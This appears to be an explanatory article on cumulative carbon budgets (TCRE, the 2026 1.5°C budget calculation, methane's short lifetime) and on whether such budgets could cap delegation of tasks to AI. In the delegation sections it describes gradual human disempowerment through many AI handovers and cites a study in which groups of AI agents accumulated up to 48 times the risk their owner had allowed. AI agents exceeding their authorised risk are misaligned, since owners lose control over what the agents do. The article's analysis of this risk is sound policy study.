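# Cumulative carbon budgets as a model for limiting delegation to AI

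## What a cumulative budget is and what delegation to AI means

A cumulative carbon budget is a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people emit over all time, set to keep global warming below a chosen temperature. Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, found that peak warming depends on total carbon dioxide emissions and is "remarkably insensitive" to when they occur. A temperature limit therefore corresponds to a number of tonnes. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of research institutions that counts emissions every year, reported in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, which would take less than four years at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year.

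Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could cause a harm that also builds up in small steps. Firms, governments and individuals hand tasks and decisions to AI systems one at a time. Hardly any single handover matters much, but together they might leave people with little say over how their societies run. A temperature limit can be converted into a number of tonnes of emissions, but it is unclear whether a limit on lost human control could be converted into a quantity of anything. At least one web page, Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, already makes this comparison. Whether it holds depends on what a cumulative budget needs in order to work, which can be described without the physics of any particular gas.

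### Stocks, flows and delegation

A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as the water in a bath. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the litres per minute from the tap. Carbon dioxide in the air is a stock and yearly emissions are a flow, and the two can move in opposite directions. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, but that emissions from land-use change, such as deforestation, will rise, raising the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The concentration in the air climbs to 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level. It would climb even if total emissions fell by 0.4%, because a tap that runs slightly slower still fills the bath. Some stocks also drain by themselves, like a bath with the plug out, and their size depends mostly on what has flowed in recently.

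Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. For example, a model now reads loan applications and rejects some of them, as a bank clerk used to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for delegation that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary software routine. Its definition covers AI systems that pass tasks to other AI systems or back to people. The broader sense is more useful here because small cases matter when the concern is accumulation.

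Delegation also has a flow and a stock. If an accounting firm hands five tasks a month to AI (the flow) and takes none back, AI is doing sixty of its tasks after a year (the stock).

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many such handovers, without a sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a town council lets an AI system plan the bus routes, then draft the budget, and later answer residents' complaints. Each step saves money and nobody objects. Ten years later, no councillor understands the budget well enough to change it, and residents who want it changed have no official they can usefully persuade.

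### Four conditions for a cap on a total

A cap on a total keeps harm below a limit only if four conditions hold. The contributions must have a common unit. They must persist once added. They must be interchangeable, which means that the harm depends only on the total and not on who adds a unit, where, or in what order. Finally, the relation between the total and the harm must be stable and known well enough to set the cap. This list is a generalisation from the carbon case, not an established test.

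A cumulative budget needs a common unit. Carbon budgets have one because a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it is emitted. The obvious candidate for delegation is a count of tasks, but drafting an email and executing a financial trade would then each count as one. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics on which tasks differ, including how much damage a failure does, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes a unit closer to money. His system would charge each action of an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf) with the loss that remains after undoing everything that can be undone.

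Persistence is a matter of degree, and a short calculation shows its effect. Suppose a gas has an average lifetime of L years and people emit m units of it each year. In the standard equation, which Seshadri (2020) uses in *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence*, the amount in the air changes each year by m, minus the amount present divided by L. After t years of steady emissions, the air holds m × L × (1 − e^(−t/L)) units. People could emit a total of 100 units at 10 units a year for ten years or at 1 unit a year for a hundred years.

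| Average lifetime | 10 a year for 10 years | 1 a year for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 63 units left | about 10 units left |
| 1,000 years | over 99 units left | about 95 units left |

The total is a good guide to the harm with the long lifetime but a poor one with the short lifetime, because the same total then leaves six times as much in the air on one path as on the other. The usefulness of the total depends on how long the lifetime is relative to the period of emissions, and Seshadri reaches the same conclusion for greenhouse gases in general. He writes warming as a function of cumulative emissions, the fraction of those emissions still in the air, and time. Cumulative accounting works if the total changes much faster than the airborne fraction, because nearly all of the change in warming then comes from the change in the total. In practice, the period of emissions has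 to be comparable to the lifetime of the gas, or shorter. Cumulative accounting could therefore work for a while for a gas that lasts several decades, if people had only recently begun to emit it.

Persistence overlaps with interchangeability, because a leak makes an old unit count for less than a new one. The two are still worth distinguishing, because units can last forever and yet differ in the harm they do. Measuring things in a common unit is therefore not enough to make them interchangeable. A pharmacist can add grams of aspirin to grams of morphine, but she can't judge the danger to a patient from the total.

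The last condition, a stable and known relation, does not require certainty. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and only 30 billion for an 83% chance. Scientists know the relation well enough to attach probabilities to different budgets, so a government can choose one based on how much risk it will take. If the best experts could say only that the limit lay somewhere between ten units and ten thousand, any budget would be a guess. The relation must also be stable. If new technology halves or doubles the harm per unit every year, a budget that was right at first will soon be wrong.

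### Nonlinear harm and unequal units

A budget does not need a fifth condition that each unit do about the same harm as the one before. Carbon dioxide comes close to meeting that condition, and most explanations of the carbon budget rely on it.

Let T be the total, and suppose that society will tolerate a harm of 50. If the harm is 2T, the cap is 25 units. If the harm is T squared, the cap is the square root of 50, about 7 units. The second curve is steeper, so the budget is smaller, but anyone who knows the curve can calculate the cap in either case. Seshadri likewise argues that cumulative accounting for the climate requires only that warming follow from total emissions, whatever the path, and that any fixed curve between the two will serve. He notes that strict proportionality holds only over a narrow range of cumulative emissions and is an idealisation elsewhere.

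A cap on the total fails when the same total can do different amounts of harm. Suppose each unit from Anna does a harm of 2, each unit from Ben does a harm of 6, and the limit on harm is 50. Ten units do a harm of 20 if they all come from Anna, which is within the limit, and 60 if they all come from Ben, which exceeds it. A regulator could cap the total at 8 units, which is safe even if Ben supplies them all, but that would stop Anna far short of the 25 she could have added on her own without exceeding the limit.

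We can correct for fixed differences like these by counting each of Ben's units as three of Anna's, which makes the total meaningful again. This stops working when the harm of a unit depends on the other units. Suppose the harm is Anna's units multiplied by Ben's. Ten units from one person alone then do no harm, while five from each do 25, and no fixed weights can express that. The same problem arises with delegation. An office that lets AI write its letters and has a person check them has delegated one task, as has an office that lets AI check letters written by people. An office that does both has delegated two, and the second delegation does more harm because of the first, since together they remove the only point at which a person would notice a mistake. Mohammadi faces a version of this problem when he tries to set prices, because the effects of AI agents are correlated and one trigger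 can set off many losses at once. He leaves pricing that accounts for this dependence as the central open problem of his design.

The order of delegation can also matter, even when the total is the same. If an airline lets software fly its short routes for a year before the ocean crossings, it will find the software's faults close to an airport, whereas an airline that starts with the ocean crossings will find the same faults far from an airport.

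A bent curve and unequal units are different problems, although in both cases the harm can seem not to be proportional to the total. With a bent curve, the seventh unit does more harm than the first, regardless of whose unit it is. With unequal units, the harm depends on whose units they are, so the total is the wrong thing to cap.

### What near-linearity adds

Even if near-linearity is not a condition, the carbon budget would be much harder to use without it. The Global Carbon Project put the remaining budgets as of January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Each tenth of a degree therefore corresponds to about 178 billion tonnes between 1.5 and 1.7°C, and about 177 billion between 1.7 and 2°C. Climate scientists call this steady slope the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN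 warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the United Nations Environment Programme uses a rounder figure of 200 billion tonnes, or five years of current emissions, for about 0.1°C of additional peak warming.

Blame is easier to divide when harm is proportional to the total, T. If the harm is 2T, each unit adds 2, and a person who added a tenth of the units caused a tenth of the harm. If the harm is T squared, the first unit adds 1 and the seventh adds 13. Late contributors can then argue that their units were no different from anyone else's, and early contributors can argue that theirs did little damage, so arithmetic alone does not settle how to divide the blame.

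The other benefit of a straight line is that it makes the budget easier to update. As long as the limit and the curve stay the same, anyone can subtract the units already used, whatever the shape of the curve. But measurements change. On a straight line, the new remaining budget is found by subtracting the harm so far from the limit and dividing the result by the harm per unit. For example, if the limit is 50, a new measurement puts the harm so far at 20, and each unit adds 2, then 15 units remain. On a curve, the calculation also requires knowing society's current position on the curve and the curve's shape from there to the limit.

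Carbon accounts show how large such corrections can be. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and subtracting that alone would have cut Climate Change Tracker's 50% budget for 1.5°C from 130 billion tonnes to about 88 billion. The budget stayed at 130 billion because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. Each tenth of a degree corresponds to roughly 177 billion tonnes, so revising the warming estimate by two to three hundredths of a degree can offset a year of the world's emissions.

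### Budgets, rate limits and ceilings

A cumulative budget limits total use and is easy to confuse with a rate limit or a ceiling on a level. A prepaid phone card has a cumulative budget, so it runs out once the caller has used all the minutes, however slowly she used them. A speed limit is a rate limit, so a driver who keeps to it may drive indefinitely. A lift's load limit is a ceiling on a level, so two people may get in as soon as two others get out.

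The 2009 research made the difference matter for climate policy. *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), a news report, explained that emitting more slowly would not prevent dangerous climate change unless people phased out emissions before the total reached a trillion tonnes of carbon (3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide). A limit on the rate alone only delays the date when the world reaches that total. Similarly, if the world kept emitting today's 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, it would use up the 150 billion tonnes left for 1.5°C in about three and a half years. At half that rate, it would take seven.

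A budget does not ensure that emissions fall fast enough either. The United Nations Environment Programme now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, the Mail & Guardian reports, although the Global Carbon Project estimates that some of the budget remains. Emissions cannot stop before it runs out. Even on the programme's most ambitious pathway, greenhouse gas emissions fall by only 18% between 2025 and 2030. If carbon dioxide emissions fell at the same rate, the remaining 150 billion tonnes would be used up by about the end of 2030.

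A ceiling on a level is equivalent to a cumulative budget as long as nothing drains away by itself. In a plugged bath, a mark on the side also limits how many litres can be poured in. If the plug is out, the bather can run the tap all day without reaching the mark, while the total poured in keeps growing. Deliberate removal differs from a leak because somebody has to do it, and a budget on the net total can give credit for it. To bring warming back down to 1.5°C this century, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently, which is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 level.

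Each of the three has a counterpart in delegation. A company could limit the number of tasks it ever hands to AI, the number it hands over in a year, or the share of its work that AI does at any one time. Taking a task back makes room for another under the third limit, but under the first it does so only if the company subtracts tasks taken back from its total, and if taking a task back undoes the effects of handing it over. At present, most organisations instead approve or refuse each action separately. In a controlled study, Mohammadi found that such checks let groups of AI agents accumulate up to 48 times the risk their owner had allowed, even though every check worked correctly.

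## The global carbon dioxide budget

Before 2009, governments usually set climate goals either to cut yearly emissions by some percentage before a certain date or to hold the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air at a chosen level, such as 450 parts per million. Neither kind of goal determines how much the planet will warm. Two countries that both halve their yearly emissions by 2050 can emit very different totals before then. Even if the concentration stays fixed, the climate takes centuries to finish warming, and scientists' estimates of the final temperature differed widely.

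### The papers of 2009

In 2009 several research groups showed that a limit on total emissions would work better. "Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne" used simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle (the movement of carbon between air, land and sea), with settings that fitted observations and the results of more detailed models, and tested a wide range of emission paths. The models predicted peak warming from a given total more precisely than they predicted warming from a given long-run concentration. A trillion tonnes of carbon would most likely cause peak warming of 2°C from carbon dioxide alone, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half that amount.

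*The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009), by Damon Matthews and colleagues, followed in June. They divided the change in temperature by cumulative emissions and found that, over decades to centuries, the ratio barely depended on how much carbon dioxide was already in the air or how fast its concentration was rising. From observations they estimated 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon, and climate models gave similar values. Higher values remained possible, because nobody knew exactly how much carbon people had released by clearing land, or how much aerosols (tiny airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight) had cooled the planet.

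Older measures, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, relate warming to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They leave out how much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays there. The new ratio relates warming directly to emissions, so it combines the uncertainty about how much carbon forests and oceans absorb with the uncertainty about how the climate responds.

Two more papers linked emissions totals to the probability of staying within 2°C of warming. Meinshausen and colleagues (2009), in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and 1,440 billion tonnes a 50% chance. Zickfeld and colleagues (2009), in *Setting cumulative emissions targets to reduce the risk of dangerous climate change*, started with the temperature limit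 and calculated the emissions it allowed. For at least a 66% chance of holding warming to 2°C, their median estimate was about 590 billion tonnes of carbon after 2000, with a range of 200 to 950 billion. They found that the allowable total did not depend on the path emissions took.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, adopted the idea in its 2013 report. It estimated that for a better than 66% chance of keeping warming from carbon dioxide alone below 2°C, total emissions since the 1860s would have to stay below about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the same as in the 2009 paper. Including warming from other pollutants lowered this limit to about 790 billion tonnes. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2021, confirmed the near-linear relation between cumulative emissions and warming and gave budgets for limits from 1.3 to 2.4°C.

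### From tonnes to degrees

TCRE is the IPCC's name for the ratio that Matthews and colleagues estimated. It converts a total into a temperature:

warming from carbon dioxide = TCRE × cumulative carbon dioxide emissions

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), the latest yearly update to the IPCC's main figures, uses a median TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Matthews and colleagues' 2009 range is about 0.27 to 0.57°C in the same units.

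The IPCC estimates that people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. They emitted about 250 billion more by the end of 2025. Multiplying this total of 2,640 billion tonnes by the TCRE gives 1.19°C of warming. Forster and colleagues put all human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C. The remaining 0.18°C is the net effect of all other human influences on the climate, including emissions of methane, which warms the planet, and sulphur, which cools it. At the 2026 rate of emissions, people would emit the trillionth tonne of carbon around 2050.

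### Why the line is nearly straight

Warming rises in a nearly straight line with cumulative emissions, which is surprising because the heat that carbon dioxide traps rises with the logarithm of its concentration. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation only at certain wavelengths, and the air already absorbs nearly all of the radiation in the middle of that range, so additional gas matters mainly at the edges. If the concentration rose from its pre-industrial level of 278 parts per million in steps of 100, the second step would add only 76% as much trapped heat as the first, and the third would add 62% as much as the first. If nothing else changed, each further tonne would warm the planet less than the one before.

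The share of each tonne of carbon dioxide that stays in the air grows as carbon accumulates, because the ocean and land sinks weaken. The ocean took up 27% of emissions between 2016 and 2025 and the land took up 22%, according to Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Project's yearly report. Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide partly through a chemical reaction that uses up carbonate ions, so it absorbs a smaller share of each further tonne. Warmer water also holds less dissolved gas, and heat and drought slow forest growth.

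Researchers can estimate part of this weakening by running models with and without the changes in climate. On that basis, Friedlingstein reports that in 2016–2025 the land sink was 19% smaller and the ocean sink 8% smaller than they would otherwise have been. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) attributes 8% of the rise in carbon dioxide concentration since 1960 to the effect of climate change on the sinks.

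The weakening sinks would cancel the logarithm exactly if a tonne emitted during the second rise of 100 parts per million left about 31% more carbon in the air than a tonne emitted during the first. The sinks do not have to offset the whole logarithmic effect, because the ocean also affects how much of the trapped heat warms the surface. Cold deep water draws heat down, but it draws down a smaller share as it warms, so the same amount of trapped heat warms the surface more.

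These effects balance closely enough, over a wide enough range, to be useful, though no law of physics requires them to. Scientists established this by running models and checking them against the record of past emissions and temperatures. The IPCC's 2013 report supported the relation only for totals up to about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and only until temperatures peak. A budget for delegation to AI could not rely on this result. Someone would have to measure the harm as delegation grew, over a long enough range to see whether total delegation predicts it.

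The balance also holds only over decades. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project's full report, puts the carbon that accumulated in the air in 2025 at 4.4 billion tonnes, 3.6 billion less than in 2024. Measured as carbon dioxide, the annual increase fell from about 29 billion tonnes to about 16 billion, although people emitted roughly the same amount in both years. The land had absorbed unusually little during the El Niño of 2023–24, a natural warming of the Pacific that brings drought to many tropical forests, but its uptake recovered in 2025. A single year's data would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of a tonne of emissions.

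### After emissions stop

A carbon budget must also allow for any warming or cooling after emissions reach zero, which climate scientists call the zero emissions commitment. If the planet kept warming for decades afterwards, people would have to stop emitting well before it reached the temperature limit.

After emissions stop, the ocean and land continue to absorb carbon dioxide, so its concentration falls and the air traps less heat, which cools the surface. The ocean has also been keeping the surface cooler by absorbing heat, but it gradually absorbs less as it warms, which warms the surface. Both effects depend on how quickly water mixes between the surface and the depths, so they proceed at similar speeds and the surface temperature stays roughly level. Matthews and colleagues built on an early form of this finding, that the warming from a single pulse of carbon dioxide stays about constant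 for decades to centuries.

By contrast, scientists expect warming to continue if the concentration of carbon dioxide stays constant. The sinks continually remove carbon dioxide, so the concentration can stay constant only if people keep emitting as much as the sinks remove. A concentration target therefore permits some emissions for centuries, and the planet keeps warming while they continue.

The temperature change after emissions stop, called the zero emissions commitment, is less certain than the near-linear relation between cumulative emissions and warming before then. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models in which emissions stopped after 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29°C, with an average of −0.07°C. An average near zero justifies leaving the commitment out of a central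 estimate. But at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a commitment of 0.1°C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, which is more than the remaining budget for 1.5°C.

### The 2026 calculation

Forster and colleagues combine five inputs, following a method that Joeri Rogelj and colleagues published in 2019.

| Input | Value used for the 1.5°C budget |
|---|---|
| Human-caused warming so far | 1.24°C (average for 2016–2025) |
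| Future warming from other pollutants | 0.10°C |
| TCRE | 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes |
| Zero emissions commitment | adds nothing to the central estimate |
| Feedbacks that the other inputs miss, such as thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

The warming that carbon dioxide can still cause is 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C. Dividing this by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives a budget of about 360 billion tonnes from the start of 2021, the midpoint of the ten years over which Forster and colleagues averaged the warming. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions and 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks leaves roughly 140 billion tonnes. The published budget from the start of 2026 is slightly smaller, at 130 billion tonnes, because the inputs here are rounded.

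The figure for warming so far comes from three statistical methods that separate human influence on temperature from natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun. Their combined range for 2016–2025 is 1.0 to 1.5°C. If the true value were at the top of that range, none of the 1.5°C budget would remain.

The allowance for other pollutants depends on assumptions about policy as well as physics. Forster and colleagues assume that the world is on its way to net zero carbon dioxide emissions and that, between 2020 and 2050, emissions of methane fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Cutting sulphur dioxide cleans the air, but it also removes particles that reflect sunlight and had been offsetting some of the warming from greenhouse gases. This can reduce the carbon budget.

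The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. For better odds, the calculation uses a higher TCRE, in case the climate is more sensitive than the median estimate. Climate Change Tracker gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance, which implies a TCRE of about 0.64°C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

Neither percentage covers uncertainty in the other inputs. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment, the other pollutants and the feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying within a low temperature limit fall below zero. A negative budget means people have already emitted too much to have that chance, unless they later remove carbon dioxide from the air.

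At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little over three years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last twice as long, until early 2032. The budget may run out before or after warming reaches 1.5°C, because the zero emissions commitment is uncertain and other pollutants also affect the temperature. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030 if it continues at its recent pace of 0.27°C per decade.

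### The estimate of 150 billion tonnes

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project published a budget of 150 billion tonnes. The budget of Forster and colleagues is 130 billion, but it probably starts a year earlier. The project counted its previous figure, 170 billion tonnes, from January 2026, so the new one presumably starts in January 2027. By then, another 43.3 billion tonnes of emissions will have reduced the 130 billion to about 87 billion, which would make the gap between the two budgets about 63 billion tonnes.

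The project's number, 150 billion tonnes, is close to the average of an old estimate and a new one. The IPCC's budget for 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Subtracting about 250 billion for 2020–2025 and 43 billion for 2026 leaves 207 billion. The average of that and the newer estimate of 87 billion is 147 billion, which rounds to 150 billion. The same calculation also works for the year before, when about 250 billion tonnes of the IPCC's budget remained. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* gave the previous edition of the Forster estimate as 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025, of which about 88 billion remained by then. The average of 250 billion and 88 billion is 169 billion, and the project published 170 billion.

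If the project does average the two, this would also explain why its budget fell by only 20 billion tonnes while people emitted 43 billion. What remains of the IPCC's budget falls each year by the amount emitted, but the budget from Forster and colleagues barely changed.

Estimates of past emissions also change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the project raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research showed that ageing cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than the project had assumed. Over five years this adds 1.5 billion tonnes, which is too little to matter here.

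### How far the estimates move

Forster and colleagues' budget is about 370 billion tonnes lower than the IPCC's budget from the start of 2020. Emissions since then explain about 250 billion tonnes of the drop. New knowledge explains the rest, roughly a third, which would have occurred even if nobody had emitted anything after 2019. Better models of other pollutants gave more weight to the cooling from aerosols, and so to the warming that will appear as people clean up the air, which lowered the budget by around 100 billion tonnes. Newer emission scenarios lowered it by about 10 billion, and faster recent warming than scientists had expected lowered it by a few tens of billions more.

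The next revision instead raised the remaining budget by roughly a year's emissions, partly because a newer version of one of the main temperature records slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

Emissions of other pollutants can change the budget by more than any of these revisions. Forster and colleagues estimate that it could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how much people cut those emissions. The budget for 1.5°C could therefore be anywhere from about 330 billion tonnes to minus 70 billion. If the cuts fail, methane accounts for much of the reduction in the budget, and it does not fit a cumulative budget in the way that carbon dioxide does.

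Other pollutants also explain why the published budgets for higher temperatures are smaller than those calculated from the TCRE alone. Dividing a tenth of a degree by the TCRE gives 222 billion tonnes, but the Global Carbon Project's budgets rise by only about 177 billion tonnes for each additional tenth of a degree. People take longer to use up a larger budget, and in the meantime other pollutants cause part of the additional warming it allows.

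### Where the line bends

Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, contains carbon that microbes turn into carbon dioxide and methane when the ground thaws. This carbon doesn't count as a human emission, but it warms the planet just as much. The 7 billion tonnes deducted for feedbacks cover permafrost and similar processes. The deduction is only a small part of the 2026 calculation, which concerns about a quarter of a degree of further warming, but it grows for higher temperature limits. If the thaw sped up beyond a certain temperature, each further tonne of human emissions would cause more warming than the one before, and the line would bend upwards.

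The line is also less reliable for removals than for emissions. A budget lets people exceed the limit and make up for it later if removing a tonne undoes the warming from emitting one. Forster and colleagues consider this likely for small amounts, but in some models it holds less well for large ones. When people remove carbon dioxide from the air, the ocean and land release some of what they had absorbed. The deep ocean also releases heat slowly, and carbon from thawed permafrost does not quickly return to the ground. Emitting 300 billion tonnes over the budget and later removing the same amount might therefore not restore the original temperature.

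Removal on that scale is far off. Friedlingstein puts removal by new methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, at 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025, less than half an hour of the world's fossil emissions. New and regrowing forests remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, but the emission figures already include this, so it does not add to the budget.

### Whether the budget can guide policy

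Some researchers consider these uncertainties too large for the budget to guide governments. Glen Peters (2018), in *Beyond carbon budgets*, pointed out that according to one study the world could emit at the current rate for another 20 years and stay within 1.5°C, while according to another it had already used up the budget. He considered both results defensible and argued that scientists should stop looking for a single correct number. Peters knows the calculations firsthand, since he works with Forster and on the Global Carbon Project's estimates.

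The method of Rogelj and colleagues addresses part of this criticism. Because it splits the budget into five inputs, scientists can see which one causes a disagreement and explain each revision, as Forster and colleagues do for the drop of 370 billion tonnes. Current estimates are also closer together than those Peters compared. From January 2027, the IPCC's old budget would last nearly five years at the current rate of emissions, and the budget of Forster and colleagues would last two. Either way, emissions would have to fall much faster than they ever have. Even with the larger budget of 170 billion tonnes that his project published in 2025, Friedlingstein said at the time that keeping warming below 1.5°C was "no longer plausible".

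The 1.5°C budget is also an unusually hard case because it is the small difference between two large numbers. An uncertainty of 200 billion tonnes is larger than the entire 130 billion tonnes remaining for 1.5°C, but only about a fifth of the 1,055 billion tonnes that the Global Carbon Project gave for 2°C. An error that makes a budget useless for planning the next few years may be tolerable for a limit that is several decades away. Peters's criticism is therefore strongest for the 1.5°C limit, which the world is about to pass.

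In *An actionable climate target*, Oliver Geden (2016) argued that governments should focus on reaching net zero emissions rather than on temperature targets, because net zero can guide policy more effectively than 1.5 or 2°C. A budget derived from a temperature target has the same weakness, since a minister who wants to delay can always hope for a higher estimate of the budget or promise to remove carbon later.

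But a date for net zero does not determine how much the planet warms. Suppose the world emits 42 billion tonnes a year at the start of 2026 and reaches zero at the start of 2050. If emissions fall in a straight line, the total is 504 billion tonnes. If they stay level until 2040 and then fall steadily to zero, the total is 798 billion. The extra 294 billion tonnes causes about 0.13°C of additional warming, although both paths reach zero on the same day. Telling such paths apart requires knowing their totals, even if nobody knows the exact limit. For a single government, however, Geden's target is easier to use. A government can see from its own accounts whether its emissions are approaching zero, but it cannot tell from a global budget how much it may emit until somebody divides that budget among countries.

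## Methane, which does not fit a cumulative budget

People add methane to the air by raising cattle, growing rice, burying waste and extracting fossil fuels. Of the greenhouse gases they emit, only carbon dioxide warms the planet more. Scientists measure this warming effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues estimate that the forcing in 2025 was 0.57 watts per square metre for methane and 2.37 for carbon dioxide.

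A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but chemical reactions in the air destroy methane after an average of 11.8 years, according to the IPCC's *Emissions metrics for two short-lived greenhouse gases*. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, by contrast, stays in the air for thousands of years. Methane therefore doesn't meet a cumulative budget's condition that contributions persist, and a limit on total methane emissions is a poor way to limit the warming they cause.

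### A stock that drains

Each year a leaky stock gains the inflow and loses an amount equal to the stock divided by its lifetime. Under steady emissions it grows until the loss equals the inflow, which gives the size at which it settles:

long-run stock = inflow × lifetime

*Demonstrating GWP* (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) models a new source that emits 4 million tonnes of methane a year for 200 years. The United Kingdom's methane emissions averaged about 4 million tonnes a year between 1990 and 2016. With the paper's methane lifetime of 12 years, the equation gives a long-run stock of 48 million tonnes. The stock reaches 63% of that level after 12 years and 95% after 36. In the paper's climate model, the extra methane also levels off after a few decades. When the source emits carbon dioxide at a steady rate instead, the carbon dioxide concentration and the temperature keep rising for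 as long as the emissions continue.

| Methane emissions | Total emitted (million tonnes) | Left in the air at the end (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tonnes a year for 10 years | 40 | 27 |
| 0.4 million tonnes a year for 100 years | 40 | 5 |
| 4 million tonnes a year for 100 years | 400 | 48 |
| 4 million tonnes a year for 200 years | 800 | 48 |

At 4 million tonnes a year, a second century of emissions doubles the total and leaves the stock unchanged.

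The natural limit for methane is therefore on the rate of emission. To keep the stock below 30 million tonnes, a country can emit 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 million tonnes a year indefinitely. Suppose its government instead set a cumulative budget of 250 million tonnes, enough for a century at that rate. If the country used up the budget in ten years, the stock would reach about 170 million tonnes, more than five times the limit. If it kept to 2.5 million tonnes a year, it would have to stop after a century even though the stock would still be below the limit.

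Temperature follows the stock with a delay. Steady methane emissions cause most of their warming in the first few decades, but the ocean takes centuries to adjust fully, so the temperature keeps rising slowly after the stock has settled. Lynch and colleagues also modelled emissions that stay level for 50 years and then fall to zero over the next 50. Much of the warming from methane reversed as emissions fell, while the warming from carbon dioxide grew until emissions had almost stopped, and then stayed.

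Like methane, some harms from delegation may diminish over time, and human skill also fades unless practice renews it. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects ten claims a week, and customers' appeals correct each mistake after ten weeks on average. About 100 wrong rejections are in force at any time, whether the system has been in use for one year or twenty. The insurer can halve that number by making half as many mistakes or correcting them twice as fast. A cap on the total number of claims the system ever handles would eventually shut it down, even though the harm had stopped growing within the first year.

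### Separate limits for separate gases

One solution is to give up on a single budget. *An alternative approach to comparing long- and short-lived emissions*, a summary of two papers, divides the gases into two baskets, one for long-lived gases and one for short-lived ones. Peak temperature depends on the cumulative emissions of the long-lived gases and the sustained emission rates of the short-lived ones, so governments could set a cumulative limit for the first basket and a maximum rate for the second. Emitters could trade allowances within a basket but not between baskets.

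Nitrous oxide lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so the right basket for it depends on how far ahead a government plans. Lynch and colleagues treat it as cumulative for policy over the coming decades, but over a thousand years it would behave like methane over a hundred.

The two baskets also show what methane cuts can achieve. If warming peaked in 2060, only about 6% of the methane emitted in 2026 would still be in the air. Cutting methane now slows warming in the meantime, which gives people more time to adapt but not more time to cut carbon dioxide. According to the same summary, methane cuts in a given decade lower peak warming significantly only if carbon dioxide emissions are already falling.

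### One unit for both gases

Governments nevertheless like to add their emissions together, so that a single target can cover methane from cattle and carbon dioxide from cars. The usual conversion factor is the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100. It is the heat a tonne of a gas traps in the century after its release, divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps in the same period. A common value for methane is 28, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On this kind of accounting, methane made up about 16% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024.

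GWP100 is easy to use because every tonne counts the same, whoever emits it and whatever was emitted in earlier years. It also gives a reasonable total for a new source that emits steadily for a century. But it hides the timing of the warming, since a tonne of methane does most of its warming in the first decades, while the "equivalent" 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide keep warming the planet for centuries.

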